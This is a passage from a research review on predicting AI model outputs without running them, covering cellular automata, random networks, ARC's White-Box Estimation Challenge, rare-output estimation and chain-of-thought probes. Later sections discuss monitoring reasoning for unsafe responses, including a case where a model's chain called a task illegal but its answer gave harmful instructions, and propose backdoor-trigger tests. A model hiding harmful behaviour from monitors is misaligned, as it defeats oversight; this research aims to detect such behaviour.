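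for all blocks $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, where $f_N$ stands for the $N$ steps of the original rule. This means that the labels alone must determine the next labels. If two sets of blocks have the same labels but lead to different ones, that choice of $P$ fails and the search moves on to another.

Rule 146, for example, sets a cell to 1 if the cell and its neighbours were 111, 100 or 001, and it produces a pattern that looks random from most starting rows. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and labelled a block 1 if it was 111 and 0 otherwise. The coarse automaton is Rule 128, in which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. One can check this by hand, because under Rule 146 three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row. A long run of 1s therefore loses one cell at each end at every step, and no new long runs appear. A run of 1,001 cells shrinks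 to 3 after 499 steps, whatever the rest of the row does.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, including many that Wolfram suspected of being irreducible. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. They could not say whether these rules have no coarse version or whether their computers were too slow to find one.

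Some of the successes are less impressive than the total suggests. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. If that block is labeled 1 and every other block 0, all the labels become 0 after one coarse step and stay there. This is a correct prediction about a universal automaton, but it is of little interest. Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), has a better example, a universal automaton with 14 states per cell. When its cells are grouped in pairs and each pair is given one of four labels, the labels never change, so they show which large structures will persist. However, part of that automaton's rule was undefined, and Israeli and Goldenfeld chose how to complete it.

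The 2006 paper also argues that nearly all automata have a coarse version at a large enough scale. The rule table for a large block is enormous but far from random, because a short program can generate it from the original rule. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules could be reduced to two labels. For random four-state automata, the success rate was about one in 16 million. The general claim rests on numerical experiments like these, and many of the coarse versions it implies may be as uninformative as the one for Rule 110.

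The results show that a system can have unpredictable details and still behave predictably at a large scale. But Israeli and Goldenfeld could not predict just any property they chose, because each automaton allows only certain labellings. An operator who wants to know whether a model's answer will be correct gains nothing if only the answer's tone is predictable. Zenil and colleagues also say that the approach reveals little about Rule 30. However, a useful forecast only has to be right most of the time, so it does not need the error-free labelling that coarse-graining requires.

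### Networks trained on automata

Researchers have also trained networks to predict automata. Networks learning to skip steps would be evidence of shortcuts. So far they mostly learn to carry out the steps, and early networks struggled to do so.

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, studied John Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that it predicts the board $n$ steps ahead without error, using $2n+1$ layers and $23n+2$ weights. Then they trained networks of the same design from random starting weights. Only about 5 percent learned to predict one step, and none learned two or more. Networks three to four times as wide learned one or two steps more than half the time, but even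 networks 24 times as wide did not reach that rate for three to five steps. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) also reports that a minimal network failed at three or more steps.

Neural networks no longer have difficulty learning to predict a single step of the Game of Life. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) reviews several successes, including LifeGPT, a transformer that predicted the next board perfectly in 109 of 110 tests. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026), a convolutional network with polynomial activation functions learned the rule in all 128 training runs.

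Longer predictions are harder because a single wrong cell can cause errors in every later board. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) showed networks eight successive boards from an automaton whose rule was absent from the training data and asked them to predict the next eight, 512 cells in all. A network with LifeGPT's design got 99.8 percent of cells right, but it got all 512 right in only 64 percent of sequences. A standard convolutional network got 96.3 percent of cells and 18.9 percent of full sequences right.

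Small changes to the design removed most of these errors. A two-layer transformer predicted 99.9 percent of sequences correctly, up from 25.8 percent, when each cell's token also included the cell's neighbourhood on the previous board. Each token then held both a situation and its outcome, so the network could look up what had happened last time. Another network that stored such pairs made no errors with 2,600 weights, while a standard transformer with 6.6 million weights got 52.7 percent right. The original failures therefore came from the networks' design and training, not from any lack of a short method. But all these networks still predicted one board at a time and used each prediction to make the next.

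Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, tested whether a network can skip steps. His transformers saw ten rows of a one-dimensional automaton with an unfamiliar rule and had to predict a later row. With four layers, they got 96 percent of cells right for the next row, 80 percent for the one after it, and less than 75 percent beyond that. Giving a network the rule did not help with the third and fourth rows. Training a network to predict the intermediate rows as well helped for two steps, but predicting further ahead required more layers. Networks needed 2 layers to predict one step ahead, 4 for two steps, 7 for three and 10 for four.

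This is what we would expect if the network simulates every step inside its layers, but it does not prove that the steps cannot be skipped. The rules were random, so the transformer needed a method that works for billions of them, and a shortcut like the one for Rule 90 works for only a few. Training a network for a long time on one rule that has a shortcut would be a fairer test of whether training finds shortcuts.

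The experiments do suggest that training can produce a network as hard to predict as an automaton. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that learned Rule 110 and made no errors in tests. The rule has only eight cases, so the network has very probably learned all of them. If so, running the network repeatedly on its own output is equivalent to running Rule 110, and a shortcut for one would work for the other. However, the researchers chose the training data to produce this result, whereas language models learn from text, much of which is repetitive.

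### Random networks

Networks with random weights are a useful comparison because mathematicians can prove things about them. Dunbar and Aaronson show that whether these networks behave like random functions depends on the activation function. In a random function, the output on one input gives no information about the output on another.

They follow the correlation $k$ between a very wide network's activations on two different inputs. If $\sigma$ is the activation function, $z$ is a standard normal variable, and the weights are scaled to keep the activations the same size from layer to layer, each layer changes $k$ to

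$$\mathcal{C}(k) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]}\sum_{m=0}^{\infty} a_m^2\, m!\, k^m$$

The numbers $a_m$ are the coefficients of $\sigma$ in a Hermite expansion, and $a_0$ is the mean of $\sigma$. For unrelated inputs, $k$ is 0, so only the term with $a_0$ remains. The inputs therefore stay unrelated if the mean is zero, and otherwise the layer makes them more alike.

ReLU never outputs a negative number, so its mean output is positive. Two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. A very deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output, up to scale, for every input, which makes it very easy to predict. With tanh, which has mean zero, the correlation shrinks towards 0. The same happens with ReLU if one subtracts $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ from its output. Dunbar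 and Aaronson prove that the outputs of such networks are close to independent if the width grows fast enough with depth, which means exponentially for most activation functions.

This independence means that someone who has seen the network's outputs on a few inputs can infer almost nothing about its output on another, but a person with the weights might still find a quicker way to calculate that output than running the network. The result also concerns networks before training. Dunbar and Aaronson cite earlier work that found ReLU networks biased towards simple functions and tanh networks towards complex ones. This suggests that a network's design affects how predictable it will be after training, but it doesn't show how much.

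### The no-coincidence conjecture

Trained networks are neither random nor designed to resist prediction. Training selects them for doing well on the training data, which a random network almost never does. Researchers at ARC think that something so unlikely must have an explanation in the network's structure. In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman turned this idea into a mathematical conjecture, inspired by the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that there is a reason for every outrageous coincidence in mathematics.

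The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits and never give two inputs the same output. A circuit has property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros leads to an output that ends in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs, and in a random circuit each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of leading to such an output. If the outputs were truly random, the probability of $P$ would be

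$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

For $n = 10$ this is about $10^{-445}$. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, the circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones.

Neyman conjectures that there is always such a reason and that a computer can check it. More precisely, the conjecture is that there is a fast program $V$ that reads a circuit and a proposed explanation $\pi$. If the circuit has property $P$, $V$ accepts at least one explanation of reasonable length. For 99 percent of random circuits, $V$ rejects every explanation. ("Fast" and "reasonable length" both mean at most a fixed power of the circuit's size.) If $V$ had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. Allowing mistakes on 1 percent of random circuits makes the conjecture much weaker.

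The choice of circuits matters. An earlier version used ordinary circuits and the property of always outputting 1. Neyman dropped it partly because many deep random circuits, much like deep random ReLU networks, output the same value for every input, so always outputting 1 was not an unlikely coincidence. The property was also too easy to check by running the circuit on a few inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version for neural networks with zero-mean activation functions, in which the rare property is that no input in a chosen set makes every output negative.

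There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits, those with property $P$ had very obvious structure, but small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to find. Dunbar and Aaronson think a proof of the conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network. If the conjecture is false, they expect inscrutable circuits to be common, including inside AI models. Neyman writes that ARC might then lose confidence that networks can be explained and change its research direction.

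Even if the conjecture is true, trained networks may not have shortcuts, because an explanation of why a network does well need not make its outputs quicker to compute. The time-lock network is fully explained by saying that it squares a number $t$ times and keeps the remainder, but knowing this does not reduce the number of squarings needed. The conjecture is also only that an explanation exists, and finding it might take longer than running the network. The conjecture is more relevant to ARC's hope of estimating rare events than to an operator who wants to predict one answer.

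### What evidence would decide the question

Nobody has been able to prove that Rule 30 has no shortcut, so a proof for a particular language model, which is far more complex, is unlikely. The evidence will have to come from experiments.

The most informative measurement would be how the computation needed for prediction grows as the model's own computation grows. Researchers could choose a property to predict and a required accuracy, then give a model problems that take it longer and longer to solve. They would compare the model with the surrogate that reaches the required accuracy using the least computation. If the surrogate's computation grows tenfold whenever the model's does, the model behaves like a system without a shortcut for that property. If the surrogate's computation hardly grows, a shortcut exists.

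A search for shortcuts in a trained network needs controls, because otherwise failing to find one means little. One control could be a network trained to run Rule 90, which has a known shortcut. Another could be a network trained to do repeated squaring modulo a large composite number, which probably has no shortcut for anyone who doesn't know the number's factors. If a search method misses the Rule 90 shortcut, we can't conclude anything from its failure on a language model. If a method appears to predict the squaring network with little computation, the test answers probably leaked into its training data.

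The prompts should also come from real use, because a capable model can carry out some computations that have no known shortcut but also writes many refusals and standard letters. If surrogates failed only when users asked for long exact calculations, Wolfram would be right about those prompts, but an operator could still predict the model's output on most others. Much stronger evidence that training produces networks like Rule 30 would be surrogates also failing on ordinary questions, and continuing to fail as they improved.

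## Whether calculation from the weights survives depth and training

ARC's cumulant propagation beats input sampling on wide random networks with few layers. Language models are much deeper, and training has adjusted all their weights. Most of the evidence on depth comes from a public contest in 2026 to estimate the average outputs of random networks. The evidence on training comes from a few experiments with small networks.

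### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026 with AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each unit in the last layer over independent standard normal inputs. The program may run the network on sampled inputs, calculate from the weights, or do both. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* states that the organisers "strongly expect" the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely.

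For each network, AIcrowd compares the program's estimates with averages over a huge number of forward passes and calculates

$$\text{score} = \text{mean squared error} \times \max(f,\ C/B)$$

Here $C$ is the computation the program used, $B$ is the budget, and $f$ is a minimum that stops inaccurate programs from winning by using very little computation. A lower score is better. Contestants reported that $f$ was 0.1 in Phase 1, so a program gained nothing by using less than a tenth of the budget. If a program goes over budget, AIcrowd replaces its estimates with zeros.

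The networks changed from round to round:

| Round | Width | Layers | FLOP budget per network | Layers ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | $6.8 \times 10^{10}$ | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ | 1/64 |

One layer of a forward pass takes about $2n^2$ FLOPs at width $n$, so the budget covers about 65,000 forward passes in every round. The averages used as the right answers took about 15,000 times as much computation, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

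### Why sampling did better in Phase 1

The best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to the organisers in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Details of the methods come from contestants' write-ups, which are not peer-reviewed and were often written with help from language models. Many of the strongest contestants published nothing. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the methods, mentions one write-up whose author looked through 1,405 graded entries and found that 864 scored better than their own.

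Plain sampling is the baseline. A single output in these networks has a variance of only about 0.04, because a deep random ReLU network gives nearly the same output, up to scale, for every input. With 65,000 runs, the mean squared error is therefore about $6.2 \times 10^{-7}$. With 6,500 runs, the error is ten times as large, but the program uses a tenth of the budget, so the score is the same. AIcrowd's reference sampler scored $6.47 \times 10^{-7}$.

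One contestant entered an analytic estimator that tracked means and covariances, then found that plain sampling with 5,000 runs beat it. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* (2026), which Anthropic's model Claude drafted, reports a 4.4-fold difference on the scored metric. The squared errors in its table, $8.37 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1.17 \times 10^{-5}$, differ by a factor of 7. The contestant tested the plain sampler on public networks but never submitted it.

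This comparison makes the calculation look worse than it is. Taking a covariance matrix through one layer requires two matrix multiplications, about as much arithmetic as $2n = 512$ forward passes through that layer. The sampler therefore did about ten times as much arithmetic as the analytic estimator, and the scoring rule did not adjust for the difference. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an update of the survey, found the two approaches about equally accurate at equal FLOPs, for width 256 and depth 32. The ratio of their errors was 1.04, with an uncertainty interval from 0.75 to 1.38.

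More fundamentally, the calculation could not use the remaining budget. Each additional run makes sampling more accurate, but the analytic error stays the same unless the program also tracks higher-order cumulants. Those helped little at this depth. Another contestant, hyojun_kwon, found that the gain from ARC's third-order version fell from a factor of 46 with 4 layers to 1.3 with 32. The fourth-order version ran out of memory at 16 layers, even with more than 60 gigabytes. ARC's matching sampling principle requires an estimator that matches sampling at every level of accuracy. For networks of this shape, the known methods matched the accuracy of about 500 runs but not that of 65,000.

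Kwon also measured how the third-order version's error grew with depth. The error grew by a factor of 3.1 from 4 to 8 layers, 7.9 from 8 to 16, and 11.8 from 16 to 32. Wu and colleagues conjecture a bound for this version that grows by a factor of 8 each time the depth doubles. The steeper growth in the last doubling suggests that the error is hard to control when a network is this deep for its width, but it can't refute the bound, because the bound contains an unknown constant.

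The contestant who lost to plain sampling tried three more accurate ways to calculate the covariances after each ReLU. None beat the crude formula that keeps only the first term of the Hermite expansion, and the exact formula did worst. The crude formula's error partly cancels the error from treating the activations as Gaussian, as in the two-unit network described earlier. Kwon found that errors in the means stay about the same size as they pass through each layer, so the errors from 32 layers add up.

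A constant correction factor worked better. The contestant pscamillo multiplied the result of the means-and-covariances calculation by 0.992, which cut its error to about a third. This matched the accuracy of the third-order version with a five-hundredth of the computation. Other contestants arrived at nearly the same factor, but nobody has derived it.

### Evenly spread directions

Contestants improved sampling mainly by choosing the inputs more carefully. The contestant who wrote the analytic estimator switched to running every random input together with its negative, which makes the inputs' mean exactly zero. He or she also transformed the inputs slightly to make their covariance matrix exactly the identity. With 10,000 runs, this sampler scored $2.88 \times 10^{-7}$, 23 times better than the analytic estimator.

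Others stopped drawing inputs at random. The contest's networks contain no added constants, so doubling an input doubles every activation. An average over Gaussian inputs therefore equals the average input length (about 15.98 for 256 variables) times the average output over inputs of length 1. Since the average length is known exactly, only the input's direction needs to be sampled.

Several teams used the same 66,048 directions, known as a Kerdock design. It consists of 129 groups, each containing 256 mutually perpendicular directions and their opposites. Any two directions from different groups are within 4 degrees of perpendicular. Contestants fit so many runs into the budget by skipping units that almost never became active and using faster matrix multiplication. skye_nygaard (2026) scored $1.55 \times 10^{-7}$ with this approach, 4.2 times better than the reference sampler.

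A better fixed set of directions would help little. The contestant kaileh57 published a computer-checked proof of this for 32-layer random networks in the limit of infinite width. For these networks, no fixed set of at most 66,048 directions, with any non-negative weights, can do more than about 0.02 percent better on average. The fixed-set method uses the mathematics of high-dimensional spheres but hardly any information about the particular network. It also assumes that other directions behave like the chosen ones, so it is not mechanistic by ARC's working rule.

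### How good the calculation could become

The first survey estimates that methods that track only means and covariances cannot score better than about $8.6 \times 10^{-7}$ at the Phase 1 shape, whatever the budget. This is slightly worse than plain sampling. The contestant trim_qewas measured where the error comes from by replacing quantities inside the calculation with their true values. With the true means and covariances at every layer, the score was $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$. Adding each unit's true skew and fourth cumulant lowered it to $8.16 \times 10^{-9}$.

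*predicting a network without running* (2026), jamesrahenry's blog post about Phase 1, argues from these measurements that formulas cannot win, because even the perfect version would barely have tied for second place. But that ranking included two entries that AIcrowd later removed. The best remaining public score is $1.845 \times 10^{-8}$, more than twice the score with true cumulants, so an analytic method with accurate enough cumulants would lead the board. The experiment does not show that anyone can calculate the true cumulants within the budget, since trim_qewas took them from elsewhere.

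Team Puffi reduced the error by compressing the fourth-order cumulants to at most four patterns of joint variation. On 30 networks, the squared error after 32 layers was 77 percent lower than with ARC's third-order version and 48 percent lower than with the fourth-order version, which took about 200 times as much computation. The error was still eight times as large as with the evenly spread directions.

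### The removed entries and the new leader

The two removed entries had scores of $9.5 \times 10^{-11}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$. Plain sampling would need tens of millions of runs to match their raw errors, hundreds of times what the budget allows. AIcrowd removed them from the leaderboard when it recalculated the public scores, and one of the contestants later returned with an ordinary score of $1.34 \times 10^{-7}$. jamesrahenry found no technical explanation for the original scores. Another contestant, mliston, reported a bug that made the FLOP counter ignore some additions, and declared one of their own high-ranking entries invalid because it had used the bug. Nobody has shown that the removed entries used it too.

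The current leading entry, by a contestant called ednacob, has about a fifth of the raw error of the evenly spread directions. No write-up had explained it by the time of the updated survey, but experiments by another contestant, andrei_bulzan, suggest one possible source of the improvement. Each of the 129 groups of directions gives its own estimate, and the usual method averages them equally. When Bulzan weighted the estimates differently for each network, using the right answers for some outputs, the error on the other outputs fell by a factor of about 5.5. Without the right answers, the best signal Bulzan could calculate removed only about 1 percent of the error.

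If someone finds a way to choose those weights from the network itself, the resulting method will combine sampling and calculation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers prize money for such work. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) describe separate prizes for ideas that improve understanding. ARC prefers mechanistic methods but also accepts clever sampling that relies on an interesting structural observation.

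All these scores come from the public leaderboard, which does not decide the prizes. AIcrowd said in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that it would rerun selected entries on new random networks. The ranking may change, because the 50 public networks seem unusually easy. According to the first survey, only 0.19 percent of random draws would have been at least as easy.

### Phase 2 and the shape of real models

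The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive, although they still expect 16 layers to be a challenge. The ratio of layers to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. Wu and colleagues conjecture a bound under which this change reduces the squared error by a factor of 64 when the calculation tracks means and covariances, and by a factor of 512 when it also tracks third-order cumulants.

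jamesrahenry's comparison also favours the new shape. At equal FLOPs, sampling overtook the basic calculation before 24 layers for width 64, at about 32 layers for width 256, and at 48 layers or more for width 1,024. The sampler made only $2n$ runs, so the result does not show which approach wins with the contest's full budget.

*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an early Phase 2 entry that used a fixed blend of 75 percent analytic estimate and 25 percent sampling. The blend had 24.85 percent less error than its baseline on 100 public networks. If the two errors are independent, these weights are best when the sampler's squared error is three times the calculation's, and the blend then has 25 percent less error than the calculation alone. This fits the reported improvement if the baseline was the calculation alone. The entry used 9 percent of the budget, and calculation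 has its greatest advantage over sampling at small budgets.

AIcrowd set a deadline of 17 October 2026 for Phase 2 entries, and a contestant wrote on its forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November. AIcrowd also planned to correct the FLOP counter and re-evaluate affected entries before contestants chose their entries for the final test.

Large language models are shallower for their width than any of the contest's networks. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and represents each token as a list of 16,384 numbers, a depth-to-width ratio of about 1/130. The comparison is rough because a transformer layer is more complicated than an MLP layer. But the networks in Phase 1 were about sixteen times deeper for their width, so depth alone may hurt the calculation less in a real model than the Phase 1 result suggests.

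### Rare outputs of trained language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC studied trained transformers with one, two and four layers. They wanted to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's most probable next token on prompts drawn from a known distribution.

They chose tokens for which this happens between once in a billion prompts and once in 100,000. To find the correct probabilities, they ran each model on about 4 billion prompts. They then limited each method to 65,536 runs per estimate. Even for the most common of these tokens, plain sampling would find fewer than one case on average in that many runs.

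Wu and Hilton tested two kinds of method. Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution $q$, in which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the change:

$$P(\text{rare output}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{rare output on } x\}\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the original probability of prompt $x$, and the last factor is 1 if the rare output occurs and 0 otherwise. Suppose the output occurs only when two particular tokens both appear, each with probability 1/1,000. With plain sampling, it occurs about once in a million runs. If $q$ raises both probabilities to 1/2, it occurs in a quarter of the runs, and each occurrence is weighted by $(1/1000)^2/(1/2)^2 = 4 \times 10^{-6}$. The average is still one in a million, but a few dozen runs give a rough estimate.

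To find a good $q$, Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which indicate how to change the prompt to make the rare token more probable. One version used them to adjust the token probabilities at each position separately. Another changed a prompt one token at a time in a random walk that favoured prompts closer to producing the rare output.

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary prompts instead of searching for ones that produce the rare token. It fits a distribution to the activations near the output and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. One version splits the final activations into a part that makes the rare token more likely and a remainder, and treats the two as independent. It then combines every first part with every remainder, which turns $n$ runs into $n^2$ artificial samples, so it can estimate probabilities far below $1/n$.

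Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. For these small models, both methods can therefore estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling. But they run the model thousands of times and generalise from the results, so their success is not evidence that calculation from the weights works. The comparison also shows that plain sampling is too weak a baseline for rare events.

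Importance sampling works only if the search finds prompts that produce the rare output, or come close. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains the solution to a time-lock puzzle that nobody has solved. Ordinary prompts would not guide the search towards the solution, so it would find no cases and estimate the probability as zero. ARC is interested in calculation because of cases like this, in which the weights might reveal a behaviour that no search can trigger.

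### Very small trained networks

In early 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small recurrent networks and transformers that it had trained on simple algorithmic tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC believed it more or less fully understood a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432, despite considerable effort. Llama 3.1 405B has nearly a billion times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network.

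ARC considers the network understood if someone can use an explanation of it to estimate its accuracy as well as sampling would with the same amount of computation. This test is demanding for such a small network because running it takes almost no computation. A person may understand roughly how the network compares numbers and still be unable to calculate how often it makes a mistake.

Trained weights and narrow layers both make cumulant propagation difficult, and the experiments do not separate their effects. It might be easier on a wide trained network than on a narrow one, even though the wide network has far more parameters.

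### Objections to ARC's programme

In his 2025 series of posts *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, David Matolcsi questioned whether anyone can find the explanations of trained networks that ARC's plans require, and whether such explanations would be enough to detect unusual behaviour or estimate rare failures.

Cumulant propagation starts from an exact description of the inputs. In the contest, the inputs are independent Gaussian variables, but nobody has an exact description of the prompts that people will send to a language model. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by drawing the tokens of their prompts independently from simple distributions. If a catastrophic output depends on a situation that arises once in a billion conversations, the estimate of the output's probability can be no better than the description of how often that situation arises.

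Another difficulty is finding the advice that ARC's estimator needs. Work on *AlgZoo* suggests that this is hard after training, even for a network with a few hundred parameters.

ARC replies that it hopes to start from random networks, its base case, and update the estimator with each step of training, so that no one has to explain a finished network from scratch. Each step changes the weights only slightly, so it should add only a little structure. Michael Winer, speaking for himself and not for ARC, adds in a June 2026 post on ARC's blog that Matolcsi's objections predate much of the current agenda, including the matching sampling principle.

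Following the network through training avoids the problem of explaining it all at once, but so far it is only a plan. ARC says that even the work on random networks is incomplete. In the contest, small errors in each of 32 layers add up until sampling does better than the step-by-step calculation. Errors could also add up over training, which can take hundreds of thousands of steps for a language model, unless later updates correct what earlier ones missed.

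### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The matching sampling principle is the claim that a good estimator exists, so a contest in which nobody finds one is weak evidence against it. The final Phase 2 results will still matter, because the organisers chose a network shape that should suit calculation. If the best entries use almost no sampling, the Phase 1 result probably arose because the networks were too deep for their width. If variations of sampling win again, depth is a more serious problem for calculation than the conjectured bound suggests. A win for a blend of calculation and sampling would be harder to interpret, and would require knowing how the blend's accuracy changes when the budget grows tenfold.

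Tests on random networks cannot show whether the method still works after training. A direct test would start with a wide random network on which cumulant propagation beats sampling, train it on a simple task, and repeat the comparison after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, counting the computation needed to find the advice. ARC's case would be much stronger if the advantage lasted until the network had learned the task, while Matolcsi's doubts would be stronger if the advantage disappeared after a few steps and no advice that could be found with a practical amount of computation restored it.

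To test calculation from the weights on rare failures, researchers could train a model to misbehave in response to a secret trigger and give the weights to a team that does not know the trigger. Importance sampling should fail if the trigger is hard enough to find. A calculation that still correctly estimated the probability of misbehavior would do something that no form of sampling can. But if the trigger depends on a cryptographic secret, the calculation may be as difficult as finding the trigger, so the test would have to include several kinds of trigger.

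## Whether long reasoning can be forecast before it ends

The networks in ARC's contest have at most 32 layers, while a language model's chain of thought can contain hundreds of thousands of layer steps, each depending on earlier ones. If current models do any computation that has no shortcut, these chains are the most likely place to find it. Some researchers look for shortcuts by training probes to forecast the result from an unfinished chain. Others restart a chain many times from the same point and count how often the result changes.

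### Forecasting whether an answer will be right

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast whether a chain of thought would reach the right answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on algebra questions (AQuA), Chinese school exercises (cn-k12) and olympiad problems. They balanced each set so that the model solved half of it, which makes guessing right 50 percent of the time. They applied a probe to the activations at the end of the prompt and again after each tenth of the chain. The baseline was a similar classifier given only a representation of the same text from BERT, an older text encoder. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

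| Model and problems | Start: probe | Start: text | Halfway: probe | Halfway: text | End: probe | End: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0 | 53.5 | 60.1 | 53.5 | 69.4 | 50.6 |
| Llama, olympiad | 76.4 | 69.1 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 75.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama, cn-k12 | 69.1 | 66.2 | 67.2 | 64.3 | 70.9 | 62.4 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7 | 60.1 | 65.1 | 63.7 | 80.2 | 71.8 |
| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8 | 68.8 | 74.2 | 68.6 | 75.9 | 69.6 |
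| Mistral, cn-k12 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 64.8 | 71.4 | 68.5 |

Before the first token, the probe beat the text baseline by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. Each test set had about 1,000 problems, so the smallest differences could be noise. Reading half the chain usually improved the forecast only slightly. The largest improvement, for Mistral on AQuA, came almost entirely in the last tenth of the chain, when a forecast can no longer save much computation. Between 60 and 90 percent of the way through those chains, the text baseline was slightly ahead of the probe.

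These chains were also short, because the software cut them off at 512 tokens. A chain that stopped before reaching an answer would presumably count as wrong, so a predictor could do fairly well by recognising which problems need long solutions.

Reasoning models, which developers train to try several approaches and check their work, produce longer chains and often state several provisional answers before the final one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split chains at words like "wait" and "alternatively" and trained a probe to predict whether the next provisional answer would be right. For an 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark, the probe was 65 percent accurate a tenth of the way to that answer, 69 percent halfway, 74 percent at 95 percent of the way, and 79 percent when the model stated it.

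They report no text-only baseline for these figures, and each forecast extends only to the next provisional answer, which may be far from the end of the chain. Still, stopping the chain once the probe's confidence in a provisional answer was high enough cut token use by up to 24 percent without reducing accuracy.

### Forecasting whether an answer will be safe

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave reasoning models harmful requests and tried to forecast whether the models would refuse. The text of the chain of thought can be misleading. In one case, it included statements that the task was illegal and that the model should not help, but the response gave harmful instructions.

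Chan and colleagues scored forecasts by F1, which has a maximum of 100 and is high only if a predictor finds most of the safe responses and is usually right when it predicts one. For s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, a linear probe at the end of the reasoning chain scored 69 on one set of requests. GPT-4.1-nano, which read the whole chain as text, scored 52, and random guessing at the right rate scored 27. In a separate test of earlier forecasts, the probe's F1 rose steadily from about 50 before the chain began to between 75 and 80 at its end. They conclude that a reliable forecast needs about half the chain, so stopping there would save at most half of the reasoning.

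The probe's advantage depends partly on which score is used. F1 changes with the threshold at which each method classifies a response as safe. The area under the precision-recall curve covers all thresholds, and on that measure a text classifier that checked the chain paragraph by paragraph beat the probe by 61 to 54 for one of three models and roughly tied with it for another. All these models had received extra training in mathematical reasoning without further safety training, which may have made their chains unusually poor predictors of their responses.

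### Answers that activations reveal before the text does

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, forecast the answer itself, by predicting which option a model would choose on multiple-choice questions. They used DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in a chain, they compared three predictions:

- a probe that combined the activations of all the tokens so far;
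- a forced answer, for which they interrupted the chain and told the model to choose at once;
- a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the chain so far and named an option only if the chain had already settled on one.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. For a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 90 percent as soon as DeepSeek-R1 had read the prompt. The probe's confidence did not change as the chain then went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 chains, the probe began at 90 percent confidence or more and never fell below it.

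Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought once the probe reached 95 percent confidence and used its prediction as the answer. This saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy.

The monitor was a weak baseline because its instructions discouraged it from working out the answer itself. A capable model that simply answered the MMLU questions would often choose the same options as DeepSeek-R1, since both would usually be right. The experiment shows that the final choice is often predictable long before the chain ends, but not that predicting it requires the activations.

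*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a model that reasons before it either acts or abstains. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe for the decision had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, no better than a text-only baseline at 0.631 once uncertainty is taken into account. The probe reached 0.976 at the end, but by then the activations may reflect what the model has just written. A probe near the end may also detect that an answer is about to appear, which *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes from information about what the final answer will be.

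### Restarting a chain from a single token

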